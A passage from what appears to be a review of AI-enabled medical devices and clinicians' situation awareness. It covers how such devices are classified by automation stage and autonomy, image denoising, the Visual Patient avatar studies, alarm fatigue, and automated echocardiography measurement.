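Radiology still accounts for 76.2% of entries, but neurology entries rose from six in 2020–2022 to 53 between January 2023 and June 2026, the largest group of them being surgical navigation and robotic guidance systems. About a quarter of all entries are now scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI. Alshahrani points out that users may notice built-in AI less than they would a separate program. This matters for situation awareness because a radiologist who doesn't know that software has reconstructed an image can hardly keep track of what the software is doing.

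It would be useful to know how many of the 1,614 entries automate each stage. The newer classifications don't answer this, because their categories cut across the stages. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries on the FDA's list in January 2026 by main function:

| Main function | Share of FDA entries |
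|---|---|
| Interpreting images and signals | 57.5% |
| Decision support and prediction | 28.0% |
| Treatment planning and support | 7.7% |
| Measurement and modelling | 5.7% |
| Workflow and information management | 1.1% |

Under the coders' rules for the 49 devices, software that finds tumours would count as decision selection and software that reconstructs images would count as acquisition, but the largest category includes both. The second category includes both triage flags and risk scores. The low share for measurement may also mislead, because software that outlines organs counts as interpretation.

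Another scheme sorts devices by clinical function, AI function and type of data. Carey, in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, describes it as an attempt to clear up confusion about what more than 1,000 authorised devices do. The scheme's largest category, with 58.0% of devices, combines measurement with locating features. Triage and image enhancement each account for 11.4%, and prediction accounts for 1.5%.

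In *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026) applied the same scheme to 36 intensive care devices in the United States and the European Union. Prediction was the main function of 13 (36.1%), so a count made up mostly of radiology devices is a poor guide to the devices an intensive care nurse will encounter.

Freyer and colleagues also found a weakness in the scheme. It classes 32 of the 36 devices as assessment tools, without distinguishing output that only adds information from output that shapes what happens next. Suppose two hospitals buy the same program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One displays the score beside the blood pressure, while the other requires staff to start antibiotics whenever the score passes a threshold. The program automates analysis in the first hospital but comes close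 to selecting the treatment in the second, and the FDA's files would not show the difference.

### Whether a diagnosis is a decision

Under the coders' rule, the third stage depends on the task, so a diagnosis counts as a decision whenever diagnosing is the task. In 2014, researchers who pooled 18 laboratory experiments on automation instead placed diagnosis in the second stage. In their medical example, a machine calls attention to abnormal symptoms at the first stage, combines them into a diagnosis at the second, and recommends a treatment at the third. An automated infusion pump reaches the fourth stage.

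The stage that Profound AI automates depends on whose definitions are used. The coders count a mark on a mammogram as a decision about cancer. Under the laboratory researchers' definitions, the mark is acquisition if it only draws the radiologist's attention to a spot, and analysis if it indicates that the spot looks malignant. It would count as a decision only if it recommended an action, such as a biopsy.

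A third version comes from *medication reconciliation*, in which staff compare the drugs a patient was taking at home with the drugs the hospital has ordered. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review, treats gathering the drug history as acquisition, finding discrepancies as analysis and resolving them as decision selection. The coders of the 49 devices classed marking a tumour on a mammogram as a decision, even though it is much like finding a discrepancy, since in both cases the machine flags a problem and leaves someone else to deal with it.

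How the stages are defined matters because researchers draw conclusions from them. The laboratory researchers found that people recovered from failures especially badly when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing an action. The study of the 49 devices repeated this warning in its discussion of assistive diagnostic software, but by the laboratory researchers' definition, most of those devices only analyse the situation. Of the 49, 35 were for diagnosis, ten were for triage and only one was for treatment. Under the laboratory definition, the count of decision devices would fall from 29 to little more than the one that recommended changes to treatment, or to about eleven if moving a scan up the queue counts as choosing an action.

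The warning may still apply to some diagnostic devices, depending on why the boundary matters. The laboratory researchers suggested that people keep a better grasp of the situation when they choose an action themselves. In their experiments, people who received only an analysis still had to choose an action. A radiologist who receives a mark over a suspected cancer may have nothing left to choose except whether to agree, like a person whose machine has selected the action. The warning should therefore carry over, even though the machine has supplied only a diagnosis.

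It carries over less well to an emergency doctor who is told that a patient has a clot in the lung. The doctor still has to weigh the risk of bleeding, pick a drug and decide whether the patient needs intensive care. Each of these steps requires thinking about the patient and gives the doctor a chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit.

So the useful question about a device is how much thinking the clinician still has to do after it gives its answer, and both definitions only roughly capture this. Calling a diagnosis a decision works well for specialists whose job ends with the diagnosis, and one can apply this definition from a description of the device. But under it, findings about "later stages" from aviation or process control do not necessarily concern the same stages. The participants in those experiments were also mostly students, and none of the tasks involved reading mammograms.

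### Devices that fit badly

Caption Guidance helps sonographers take ultrasound images of the heart. It gives them real-time guidance and assesses the quality of the image. The coders classified it as action implementation because it decides when the image is good enough and then captures it automatically.

For a cardiologist waiting to find out whether a patient's heart is failing, the whole ultrasound procedure is information acquisition. The classification changes because each of the four stages can contain smaller versions of all four. For example, taking an ultrasound picture involves seeing the image, judging it, deciding to keep it and pressing a button. FluoroShield raises the same problem because it acts on the X-ray machine, not on the disease. The ultrasound device and FluoroShield were the only two of the 49 devices in the action category, so none of the 49 carried out a treatment.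 Predictions about clinicians losing track of how a patient responds to automated treatment therefore don't apply to either device.

A triage flag is harder to classify. BriefCase checks scans as they come in for suspected findings, such as bleeding inside the skull or a clot in the lung, and notifies the radiologist. The coders classified this as an autonomous decision because no clinician has to approve the flag. But a radiologist still reads every scan, so the flag arguably only directs attention, which is acquisition in the laboratory researchers' scheme. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how people view automation in judges' work, also places filtering and prioritising information under acquisition.

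The two readings concern different decisions. The software decides which scan somebody should read next, but it only offers a hint about whether the patient has a bleed, and the radiologist makes that decision. An error in either the order or the hint can cause harm. When the FDA authorised ContaCT, an early triage device, it noted that a missed finding could delay a patient's care and that a false alarm could push other patients down the list. The software may have judged those other patients' scans correctly, and the radiologist can't prevent their delay by reading carefully.

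A language model that summarises a patient's record and suggests a diagnosis automates at least three stages. Retrieving last month's blood tests is acquisition. Stating that the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since March is analysis, because the record may not say so anywhere. Suggesting that a new drug caused the damage is decision selection. The program counts only as a decision device if devices are classified by the highest stage they automate.

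That label hides the summary, which is the part most likely to mislead the doctor. If the summary leaves out the date on which the patient started the drug, the suggested diagnosis may be wrong, and the doctor who checks it against the summary will find that the two agree. Coding the summary and the suggestion separately would show that the doctor has lost an independent source of evidence. But the summary would be hard to classify, since the acquisition category requires raw data and a paraphrase isn't raw, even if every statement in it is true.

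This case doesn't yet appear on the FDA's list. As of September 2026, the agency had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of such devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards.

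### How firm the categories are

The two coders worked independently before settling their differences, so their agreement gives some idea of how clear the categories were. Their intraclass correlation was 0.70 for the stage (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82) and 0.97 for autonomy (0.95 to 0.98). This measure compares disagreement between coders with the differences between devices, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

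This gap arises partly because 43 of the 49 devices fell into two neighbouring stages, and the coefficient drops when the devices differ little from each other. But the stages were also harder to code. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the same amount of disagreement would have produced a coefficient of only about 0.8 if the devices had been as spread out across the stages as they were across the autonomy classes.

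Autonomy is probably easier to code than stage because it is often written down. If a device's approval requires a clinician to verify the output, coders have little to disagree about. To code the stage, they must judge what the clinical task is and whether the output completes it. Breast density, for example, affects the risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see. A program that reports the percentage of dense tissue has made a measurement. If it converts that percentage into a standard density grade, it has made a classification, which the coders treated as a decision, although the radiologist may learn almost the same thing from either output.

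High agreement between the coders would not settle the dispute over diagnosis either, because both used the same definitions. Two people who had agreed to call diagnosis "analysis" might have matched each other just as closely while putting most of the 29 devices in a different stage. Rowe and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.94 for their five functions, with initial agreement on 96.3% of 1,482 American and Australian entries, partly because they had settled hard cases in advance. One of their rules, for example, placed triage software under decision support. Such rules make the counts reproducible but leave the classification of triage ambiguous.

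The stage a device automates is more relevant to claims about situation awareness than its autonomy class, because it describes what a clinician stops doing rather than what the manufacturer intended. But the stage is also the less reliable description.

### Billing codes and autonomy scales

American doctors bill for their work using codes that the American Medical Association maintains. Since January 2022, an appendix to the codes has divided the work of machines into three categories. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains them. An assistive service detects something clinically relevant and leaves the analysis to the physician. An augmentative service analyses or measures data in a clinically meaningful way, but the physician still interprets the result. An autonomous service interprets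 the data and reaches a conclusion without the physician's involvement.

"Assistive" therefore means in the billing codes that the machine only detects, whereas the coders of the 49 devices used it for any device whose output a clinician had to confirm, whatever stage it automated. Software that marks mammograms is assistive in both schemes, but the billing codes rank it below software that measures, while the coders' scheme places detection at a later stage than measurement.

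The table applies the definitions to devices from the count. Frank and colleagues give computer-aided detection and the retinal examination as examples, but the other billing entries are interpretations.

| Device | Stage in the count of 49 | Stage if diagnosis is analysis | Billing category |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubtleMR, which cleans up scans | Acquisition | Acquisition | None fits well |
| Icobrain, which measures brain volumes | Analysis | Analysis | Augmentative |
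| Profound AI, which marks possible cancers | Decision selection | Acquisition or analysis | Assistive |
| BriefCase, which flags urgent scans | Decision selection | Acquisition, if the flag only directs attention | Probably assistive |
| IDx-DR, which reports diabetic eye disease | Decision selection | Analysis | Autonomous |

The billing scheme suits its purpose, which is to describe the machine's work relative to the physician's so that insurers can pay for both. A mark on a mammogram saves the radiologist no work, because the radiologist still has to read the whole image. Frank and colleagues note that complicated output can increase a physician's work. But the amount of work a device saves doesn't determine its effect on awareness, because a mark that saves no time could still change where the radiologist looks.

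The billing scheme divides its autonomous category into three levels. At the first level, the machine offers options that a clinician can contest and must act on. At the second, it initiates a diagnosis or treatment but alerts the clinician, who can override it. At the third, it goes ahead, and the clinician must take the initiative to stop it. These levels closely resemble the older distinction between approving and vetoing, and they describe the clinician's opportunity to intervene better than the single class of autonomous decisions does.

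Newer scales for medical agents (programs that plan and carry out several steps using other software) require a system to do much more before it counts as autonomous. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose three levels. An assisted agent drafts or suggests, and a clinician confirms every decision. A cooperative agent breaks a task into parts and uses specialised tools, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent would run a workflow from checking the image to writing the report and booking the next appointment, and would call a human only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no current system fully reaches this level.

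An autonomy level means little unless the boundaries of the task are also specified. Fourteen devices already provided autonomous decisions in 2020, but these could be narrow. IDx-DR, for example, answers one question about one kind of photograph without a doctor checking the answer. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) describe clinical AI along eight dimensions, including the patient's condition, the care setting and the authority assigned to the machine. These dimensions combine in billions of ways, and they argue that success in one combination provides little evidence about another. No hospital could test them all, but the argument is a good reason not to assume that a program that works under a specialist's supervision will work as well without it.

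Scales for machines that handle instruments include monitoring, which has no stage of its own in the four-stage model. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes international guidance that divides autonomy into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. An infusion system that checks whether its own dose has worked, for example, automates monitoring and so takes over one of the main ways a nurse keeps up with the patient. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of the surgical robots the FDA has cleared are at the lowest of five levels of autonomy, where the surgeon keeps complete control, and 6% are at the third, where the robot can perform a task under supervision.

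Several recent proposals rate autonomy on more than one dimension. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, define autonomy as shared by the clinician, software and robot, and report it on four linked dimensions. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* recommends rating perception, planning, execution and workflow management separately. However, it rates the whole system by the highest level of execution that the clinician has delegated, which loses some of the detail.

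Rating each stage separately would help with the language model. If a doctor has to confirm its suggested diagnosis, it is an assisted agent, the lowest level on Zhu and colleagues' scale. Under the billing scheme, it might count as autonomous at the first level, because it interprets the record and offers a diagnosis that the doctor can contest. Neither label shows that the doctor may have read the model's summary instead of the record.

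## Automating acquisition: image enhancement, monitor displays and alarms

Automating information acquisition changes what clinicians see and hear. A machine may clean up a scan, redraw a monitor's readings as a picture, or sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. In theory, clinicians then perceive more of what the machine makes prominent and less of what it leaves out. Researchers have tested this most directly for monitor displays. For image enhancement, the danger that clinicians will miss what the software leaves out is mostly an inference from how the software works.

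### Removing noise from scans

MRI and CT scans contain noise, random specks that can hide small details. A scanner can reduce noise by collecting more data, but this takes longer in MRI and exposes the patient to more radiation in CT. Repeating an MRI measurement four times and averaging the results halves the noise but takes four times as long. In CT, halving the dose raises the noise by roughly 40%. Software that removes noise after the scan lets a hospital scan faster or use less radiation.

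Developers often train such software on pairs of images of the same anatomy, one noisy and one clean. The software estimates the clean image from the noisy one, and training adjusts it to reduce the difference between its estimate and the real clean image. In the hospital it receives only the noisy image. Its output then depends partly on the measurements and partly on what similar anatomy looked like in the training images.

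A simplified calculation shows how this can erase a lesion. Suppose that one point in a brain scan has an average brightness of 100. The true brightness varies between patients with a standard deviation of 5, and noise adds errors with a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a bell curve, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is:

estimate = 100 + w × (measured brightness − 100)

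Here w is the variance of the true brightness divided by the total variance, which is 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2. If a tiny lesion makes the point measure 120, the software outputs 104 and the lesion almost vanishes. If a larger lesion brightens 25 neighbouring points by the same amount, averaging over them cuts the noise variance from 100 to 4. This raises w to 0.86, and the software outputs about 117. Real programs follow far more complicated rules, but small and unusual details remain the hardest to tell from noise.

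The software can also add a detail that is not there. If a few specks of noise happen to line up like a short piece of blood vessel, a program trained on thousands of scans full of vessels may turn them into a clean line. Radiologists can tell from the graininess of the original scan not to trust fine detail there, but they lose this cue when the software removes the noise.

If the original image is kept, a radiologist who finds a suspicious spot in the cleaned image can look for it in the original, but faint spots are hard to see there because of the noise. A second scan would be a better check, because a real lesion should appear again, unlike a chance pattern of noise. If the software has erased a lesion, radiologists are unlikely to do either check because they see nothing suspicious in the cleaned image.

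The count of FDA devices recorded what image-enhancing programs do to a scan, but it did not measure what radiologists noticed when using them. Ratings of sharpness or savings in scanning time would not measure this either. To test it directly, researchers could add artificial lesions to the raw data, run the software, and ask radiologists to describe what they see in the images with and without enhancement.

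### From vital signs to a picture

An ordinary patient monitor shows each vital sign as a number or a wave. Anaesthetists have to read the numbers one after another, because the eye sees sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. The Visual Patient avatar shows the same readings as an animated human figure. Its body pulses with the heartbeat and expands further when blood pressure is high. Its skin turns purple when blood oxygen is low. It breathes out a cloud whose size represents the carbon dioxide level. Ice crystals surround it when the patient is cold, and its eyes open when brain activity is high.

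*Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* describes how the designers revised the figure over three rounds of tests with 150 anaesthesia staff. In the first version, low oxygen turned the figure's skin bright blue, but several people thought this meant the patient was cold, so the designers changed the colour to purple.

David Tscholl and Christoph Nöthiger, anaesthetists at University Hospital Zurich who also fly aeroplanes, took the idea for the avatar from cockpit displays that draw the terrain ahead. Philips (2023) launched it commercially as an option on some of its monitors. According to the conflict-of-interest statement in *Qualitative Exploration of Anesthesia Providers' Perceptions Regarding Philips Visual Patient Avatar*, by Hunn, Lunkiewicz and colleagues (2024), the University of Zurich and Philips hold the patents, and both inventors receive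 consulting and lecturing fees and may receive royalties. Tscholl also receives research funding and sits on a Philips advisory board. Both men co-wrote the recall, eye-tracking, simulation and survey studies of the avatar, so a replication by an unconnected group would be especially valuable.

Philips promoted the avatar by claiming that poor situation awareness is "responsible for 81.5% of anesthesia-related errors". That number comes from the German incident reports, which cannot show how many errors poor awareness caused.

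### Whether "too low" is still acquisition

The avatar sorts readings into categories, usually too low, normal and too high, so about 300 possible pulse rates are reduced to three categories. The coders of the 49 devices required acquisition devices to keep data raw, so under their rule the avatar on its own automates analysis. The developers' account of its purpose also suggests this, because they explain that the figure's open eyes save an anaesthetist from having to work out the depth of anaesthesia from a brain-activity index of 85. Under the laboratory researchers' definition, however, a machine that calls attention to abnormal symptoms is only acquiring information.

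Analysis seems the better description, because "too low" depends on a limit that somebody chose, and the limit may not suit the patient. One anaesthetist who responded to Hunn and colleagues' survey said that during chest surgery, a figure that changes colour at an oxygen saturation of 92% is often more confusing than helpful. A reading of 92% is the same measurement in every patient, but the colour change adds a judgement that it is too low, which this anaesthetist didn't share.

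Screen layout also matters. University Hospital Zurich normally shows the avatar beside the ordinary numbers and waves, so an anaesthetist can use the avatar to decide which number to read and still see the raw data. Used this way, the avatar works much like an alarm without sound.

### What clinicians recalled after a glance

The first comparison of the avatar with an ordinary monitor involved 32 anaesthetists and anaesthesia nurses. They watched videos of a monitor for 3 or 10 seconds, then reported the state of 11 vital signs from memory. They recalled more than twice as many with the avatar as with the ordinary monitor after 3 seconds, and slightly less than twice as many after 10, though Philips announced that the number more than doubled at both durations. Observers in operating theatres have found that anaesthetists look at the monitor for only one or two seconds at a time, so 3 seconds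 is not artificially short.

Eye trackers recorded the same sessions, and *The Mechanisms Responsible for Improved Information Transfer in Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring* (Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) reports usable recordings from 30 of the 32 participants. Viewers fixated a median of 10 vital signs with the avatar and 6 with the ordinary monitor. The avatar's design partly guarantees this result, because the researchers counted a sign as fixated if it lay within two centimetres of the point of gaze, and one look at the avatar's body takes in pulse, blood pressure, oxygen, temperature and muscle relaxation at once. Seeing several signs in one look is an advantage, but the higher count doesn't mean that viewers searched more thoroughly.

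The recall test was modelled on SAGAT, so it measured awareness, but only at the level of perception. Its questions also favoured the avatar, because the possible answers ("too low", "safe", "too high" and "no recall") were nearly the avatar's own categories. Someone who had seen a number had to remember it, remember the normal range and compare the two. If the researchers had asked for the blood pressure itself, people who had seen only the avatar could not have answered. They also could not have said whether the pressure had been falling, because that version of the avatar didn't show trends.

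The scenarios mixed abnormal readings at random so that participants could not infer one sign from another. This tests perception more cleanly, but it excludes a kind of inference that experienced anaesthetists do well. When a real patient is bleeding, for example, a fast pulse is a reason to check the blood pressure.

Later experiments made the task harder. In one, 30 participants watched an animated cat with a monitor 45 degrees to the side, and 28 of them were better at noticing which vital sign had changed when the monitor showed the avatar. In another, 38 participants did mental arithmetic while watching the monitor and still recalled more with the avatar. A third showed six patients on one screen, two of them critically ill. After 10 seconds, participants recalled a median of 11 vital signs with the avatar and 7 with numbers, but after 30 seconds there was no significant difference.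 Philips advertises the 10-second result, a gain of 57%, without mentioning the 30-second one. These results suggest that the avatar helps most when people have little time or attention to spare.

A version for intensive care also shows the patient's tubes, catheters and sensors. Bergauer, Braun and colleagues (2023) tested it on 25 nurses and 25 physicians from five hospitals in Switzerland, Germany and Spain, who saw each case for 15 seconds. On average, they got 14.1 of 22 items right with the avatar and 11.3 with an ordinary monitor. For vital signs alone, the rate of correct answers was only about 10% higher with the avatar, which can account for little more than one of the 2.8 extra items. The rest of the gain must have come from the tubes and other equipment, which the avatar draws where they enter the body. Participants did significantly better with the ordinary monitor on tidal volume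 (the size of each breath) and arterial blood pressure, and the latter is a serious weakness in a display meant for intensive care.

### Simulated emergencies

Recalling more from a video is useful only if it helps clinicians treat patients. In May 2020 the Zurich group tested 52 teams, each with an anaesthetist and a nurse anaesthetist, on a full-size patient simulator. Every team handled three ten-minute emergencies: a severe narrowing of the airways, a heart attack, and malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs. They used an ordinary monitor for one, the avatar alone for another, and a split screen with both for the third, in random order.

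The main measure was how soon teams carried out critical tasks. Teams with the split screen did so at 1.13 times the rate of teams with the ordinary monitor (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.33). The researchers had decided in advance to count a display as no worse if the whole interval was above 0.9. The split screen met this standard but was not shown to be better than the ordinary monitor. For the avatar alone, the ratio was 0.98 (0.83 to 1.15), which does not rule out a meaningful delay.

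The most encouraging result is that, at any given moment, teams using only the avatar were 1.78 times as likely to correctly name the cause of the emergency aloud if they hadn't already (1.13 to 2.81). This was a secondary measure, and a team may know the cause before anybody mentions it, but naming the cause is closer to comprehension than recalling that the temperature was "too high". The gain was with the avatar alone, whereas the hospital later adopted the split screen.

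Perceived workload did not differ, although participants in the video studies had generally found the avatar less demanding. Participants rated both new displays as less usable than their usual monitor. They had years of practice with numbers and almost none with the avatar, which could explain both the low ratings and the lack of faster treatment.

*Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies* analyses eye-tracking recordings of the team leaders, 99 of which were usable out of 156. The researchers expected people to need less time looking at the avatar, but found no significant difference. Leaders looked at the monitor for a median of about 30 seconds in ten minutes. With the split screen, they spent 24.3 seconds on the numbers and 6.8 on the avatar. Perhaps they could quickly see from the avatar which number to check, or perhaps they mostly ignored it.

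*User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* (Akbas, Said and colleagues, 2022) collected comments from 92 of the simulation participants, one of whom admitted to having barely looked at the avatar. Of 307 usable comments, 39 were complaints that the avatar lacked numbers or other detail, and 23 were complaints that the split screen showed too much. These comments are opinions about the displays and don't measure what participants knew about the patient.

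### The avatar in real operations

University Hospital Zurich introduced the avatar in its operating theatres in March 2023. Three months later, Hunn and colleagues surveyed 377 staff, of whom 63 replied. They made 51 positive comments and 88 suggestions for improvement. The most common complaint, in 33 comments, was that staff could not adjust the limits at which the avatar changed. They could adjust the limits for the audible alarms, so the avatar could show a problem while the alarm stayed silent. One respondent found the pulsing avatar unusable for patients with a fast heartbeat and compared it to a stroboscope.

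The survey measured staff preferences at the hospital where the avatar was invented, and only a sixth of staff answered. *Study protocol Effects of Philips Visual Patient Avatar on vital sign deviations* describes a larger before-and-after comparison in Zurich and New York. Its main outcome is the time that vital signs spend outside their limits per hour of anaesthesia. This is closer to what matters for patients, but it won't measure awareness either. If blood pressure is better controlled after the hospitals introduce the avatar, staff may have noticed problems sooner, or something else may have changed.

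### How alarms direct attention

A vital-sign alarm needs only a reading and a limit. Suppose a nurse is washing one patient when another patient's oxygen saturation falls to 88%. The monitor compares 88 with a limit of 90 and sounds. The nurse looks up and perceives a fall that would otherwise have gone unseen. The comparison is a trivial piece of analysis, but its purpose is to direct attention, and the nurse still has to find out what is wrong. (Alerts for sepsis, which combine several readings into an estimate of risk, do more of the interpreting.)

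The limit also determines how often the alarm sounds unnecessarily. A limit close to normal detects problems early, but coughs and loose sensors can also set off the alarm. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* explains that manufacturers accept many unnecessary alarms so that their devices miss few emergencies.

Published rates of false alarms vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. An alarm is false if the reading is wrong, for example because a sensor has slipped. It is non-actionable if the reading is right but no one needs to act, as when a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about one every 90 seconds, of which 15.3% were false and 70.8% valid. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives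 the often-quoted range of 85–99%, but this includes clinically insignificant alarms as well as false ones, so both sets of figures can be right if most valid alarms require no action.

### How false alarms dull the response

Suppose a monitor sounds 100 alarms in a shift and five need action. A nurse who hurries to every alarm makes 95 unnecessary trips, often leaving another patient to do so. Because most alarms need no action, it is sensible to finish the current task first, but this also delays help when one of the five sounds. Researchers call this loss of responsiveness alarm fatigue.

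A nurse who responds slowly to an alarm may have heard it and assumed that it was harmless, which is an error of comprehension. Or the nurse may no longer notice the sound, which is an error of perception. The slow response looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask the nurse which alarms had sounded and what had caused them.

The usual account of alarm fatigue is plausible but has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, or agreed on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 German nurses, who rated their own fatigue. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer, although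 one might expect more exposure to make it worse. The sample was small, and nurses may not know which alarms they have stopped noticing.

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites an FDA count of 566 alarm-related deaths. "Alarm-related" is a broad label, so the total alone does not show how many patients died because staff had grown used to the alarms.

### Attempts to reduce the burden

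Training improves responses to alarms somewhat. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual on alarm management, and to 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating counted as ineffective. This measures behaviour and may misjudge awareness. For example, a nurse who is turning a patient may silence an alarm because they already know why the sensor has lost its signal.

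Another approach is to set alarm limits for each patient. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study by Bi and colleagues in which training that included individual settings reduced both fatigue and false alarms. However, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), which drew on monitor data from 461 intensive care patients, found that nurses often leave the default limits in place. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) suggests that competing demands and alarm fatigue itself may be the reasons, which would mean that fatigue makes nurses less likely to change the settings that contribute to it.

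A monitor could also delay its alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms from devices that measure pulse and blood oxygen lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers take this as a sign that many were unwarranted. Some may have been short because they brought help quickly, as a nurse beside the cot can take well under 30 seconds to rouse a baby who has stopped breathing. A 30-second delay would silence most of these alarms, but it would also delay help by half a minute for every baby in real trouble.

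## Automating analysis: measurements, risk scores and summaries of the record

Software that automates information analysis supplies a measurement, a risk score or a summary, but leaves clinicians to answer the clinical question. This information could help comprehension, and a series of measurements could help projection by showing whether the patient is improving or getting worse. But clinicians also come to understand a patient by measuring and comparing things themselves, so the effect on their situation awareness depends largely on whether they still look at the data behind the result.

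### From ultrasound video to a percentage

The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pumps out with each beat. A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after contracting has an ejection fraction of (120 − 50) / 120, or 58%. A value below 40% is clearly reduced, and doctors start to consider an implanted defibrillator at about 35%.

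To measure it by hand, a sonographer films the heart with ultrasound and picks a video that shows all four chambers. The sonographer finds the frame in which the left ventricle is fullest and the one in which it is emptiest, then traces its inner wall on both. Software cuts each outline into a stack of thin discs and adds up their volumes:

volume = sum of π × (disc diameter / 2)² × disc thickness

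Guidelines recommend repeating this over several heartbeats, because beats vary, but busy laboratories often trace only one or estimate the value by eye.

EchoNet, a program trained on 7,465 videos from Stanford's hospitals, uses two neural networks. One outlines the ventricle in every frame, and the changing size of the outline shows when each beat occurs. The other estimates the ejection fraction directly from a 32-frame video clip for each beat, and the program averages these estimates. The ejection fraction isn't calculated from the outline, so a cardiologist who confirms that the outline follows the ventricle's wall hasn't checked the ejection fraction.

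Someone who traces the wall by hand has to look along its whole length twice. They may notice that the border is too blurred to trust, or that one stretch barely moves, which can point to a blocked artery. A clinician who receives only the percentage sees none of this. This suggests that they understand the heart less well, but neither of the two trials described next tested that by asking readers what they had seen.

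### Machine and human measurements compared

The best comparison comes from He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*. They randomly assigned each of 3,495 old heart scans from a Los Angeles hospital to a sonographer or an AI model for the initial tracing. A cardiologist then saw the whole scan with the tracing on it and could adjust the tracing before giving the final ejection fraction. The cardiologists didn't know which had made the tracing. When asked to guess, they were right about 32% of the time, wrong 24% of the time and unsure the rest of the time.

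The cardiologists changed the initial value by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the machine's cases and 27.2% of the sonographers'. This could mean that the machine was more accurate or that its tracings looked more convincing. He and colleagues therefore also compared the final values with those cardiologists had reported when the patients were first scanned. The two differed by an average of 6.3 points after a machine tracing and 7.2 after a sonographer's, so the machine does seem to have given the cardiologists a slightly better starting point.

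The cardiologists' final values stayed close to the starting values they were shown. After a machine tracing, the final value differed on average by 2.8 points from the one on the screen and by 6.3 from the earlier cardiologist's. He and colleagues attribute this difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Because of the blinding, special deference to computers can't explain the difference, and sonographers' tracings anchored the cardiologists too.

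The cardiologists made at least some change to 63% of the machine's values, so they were looking at the images and not just clicking "accept". They spent a median of only 54 seconds on each scan. A scan usually contains 60 to 120 videos, so they can't have watched them all, though measuring the ejection fraction takes only one or two. The trial excluded 274 scans because sonographers could not trace the ventricle, and an apparently certain value from a machine would most need checking on those scans.

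Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers*, studied four sonographers in Tokyo who scanned 585 patients over 38 days. On half of the days, chosen at random, software made most of the measurements and the sonographers reviewed its traces. On those days, examinations took 13.0 minutes instead of 14.3, and the reports contained 85 measurements instead of 25.

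People probably can't examine 60 extra measurements closely in less time. But the sonographers and the cardiologists who finalised the reports did change some values. They left more than 90% of values essentially unchanged for nearly every measurement, but only 70.6% for the width of the contracted ventricle. Independent reviewers rated 41% of images excellent on days with the software and 31% on days without. Sakamoto and colleagues think the sonographers put the attention they saved into getting better pictures, which would improve perception for whoever reads the scan next. The patients were mostly healthy people having routine checks, so a careless reader would have had few abnormalities to miss.

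### When the number is wrong

In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) ran EchoNet and a newer program, PanEcho, on 4,010 videos from a Boston hospital. EchoNet's estimates of ejection fraction were off by an average of 6.6 points and PanEcho's by 6.3, no worse than the disagreement between cardiologists in the Los Angeles trial. However, both programs tended to overestimate low ejection fractions, which made weak hearts look stronger.

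On scans in which staff had injected a contrast agent to make the chamber easier to see, EchoNet gave ejection fractions between 50% and 70% whatever the true figure, probably because its training videos included no contrast scans. Patients who had contrast were more often obese and had weaker hearts on average. If such a patient's true ejection fraction were 25%, EchoNet might report 55%, which looks normal. A cardiologist watching the video would see that the ventricle hardly moves, but a doctor who reads only the report would have no sign of the error.

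One remedy is for software to withhold measurements that seem likely to be wrong. Kabra and colleagues trained a model to predict EchoNet's errors. Keeping only the half of scans with the lowest predicted error reduced the average error from 6.1 points to 5.2, a small improvement for discarding half of the measurements.

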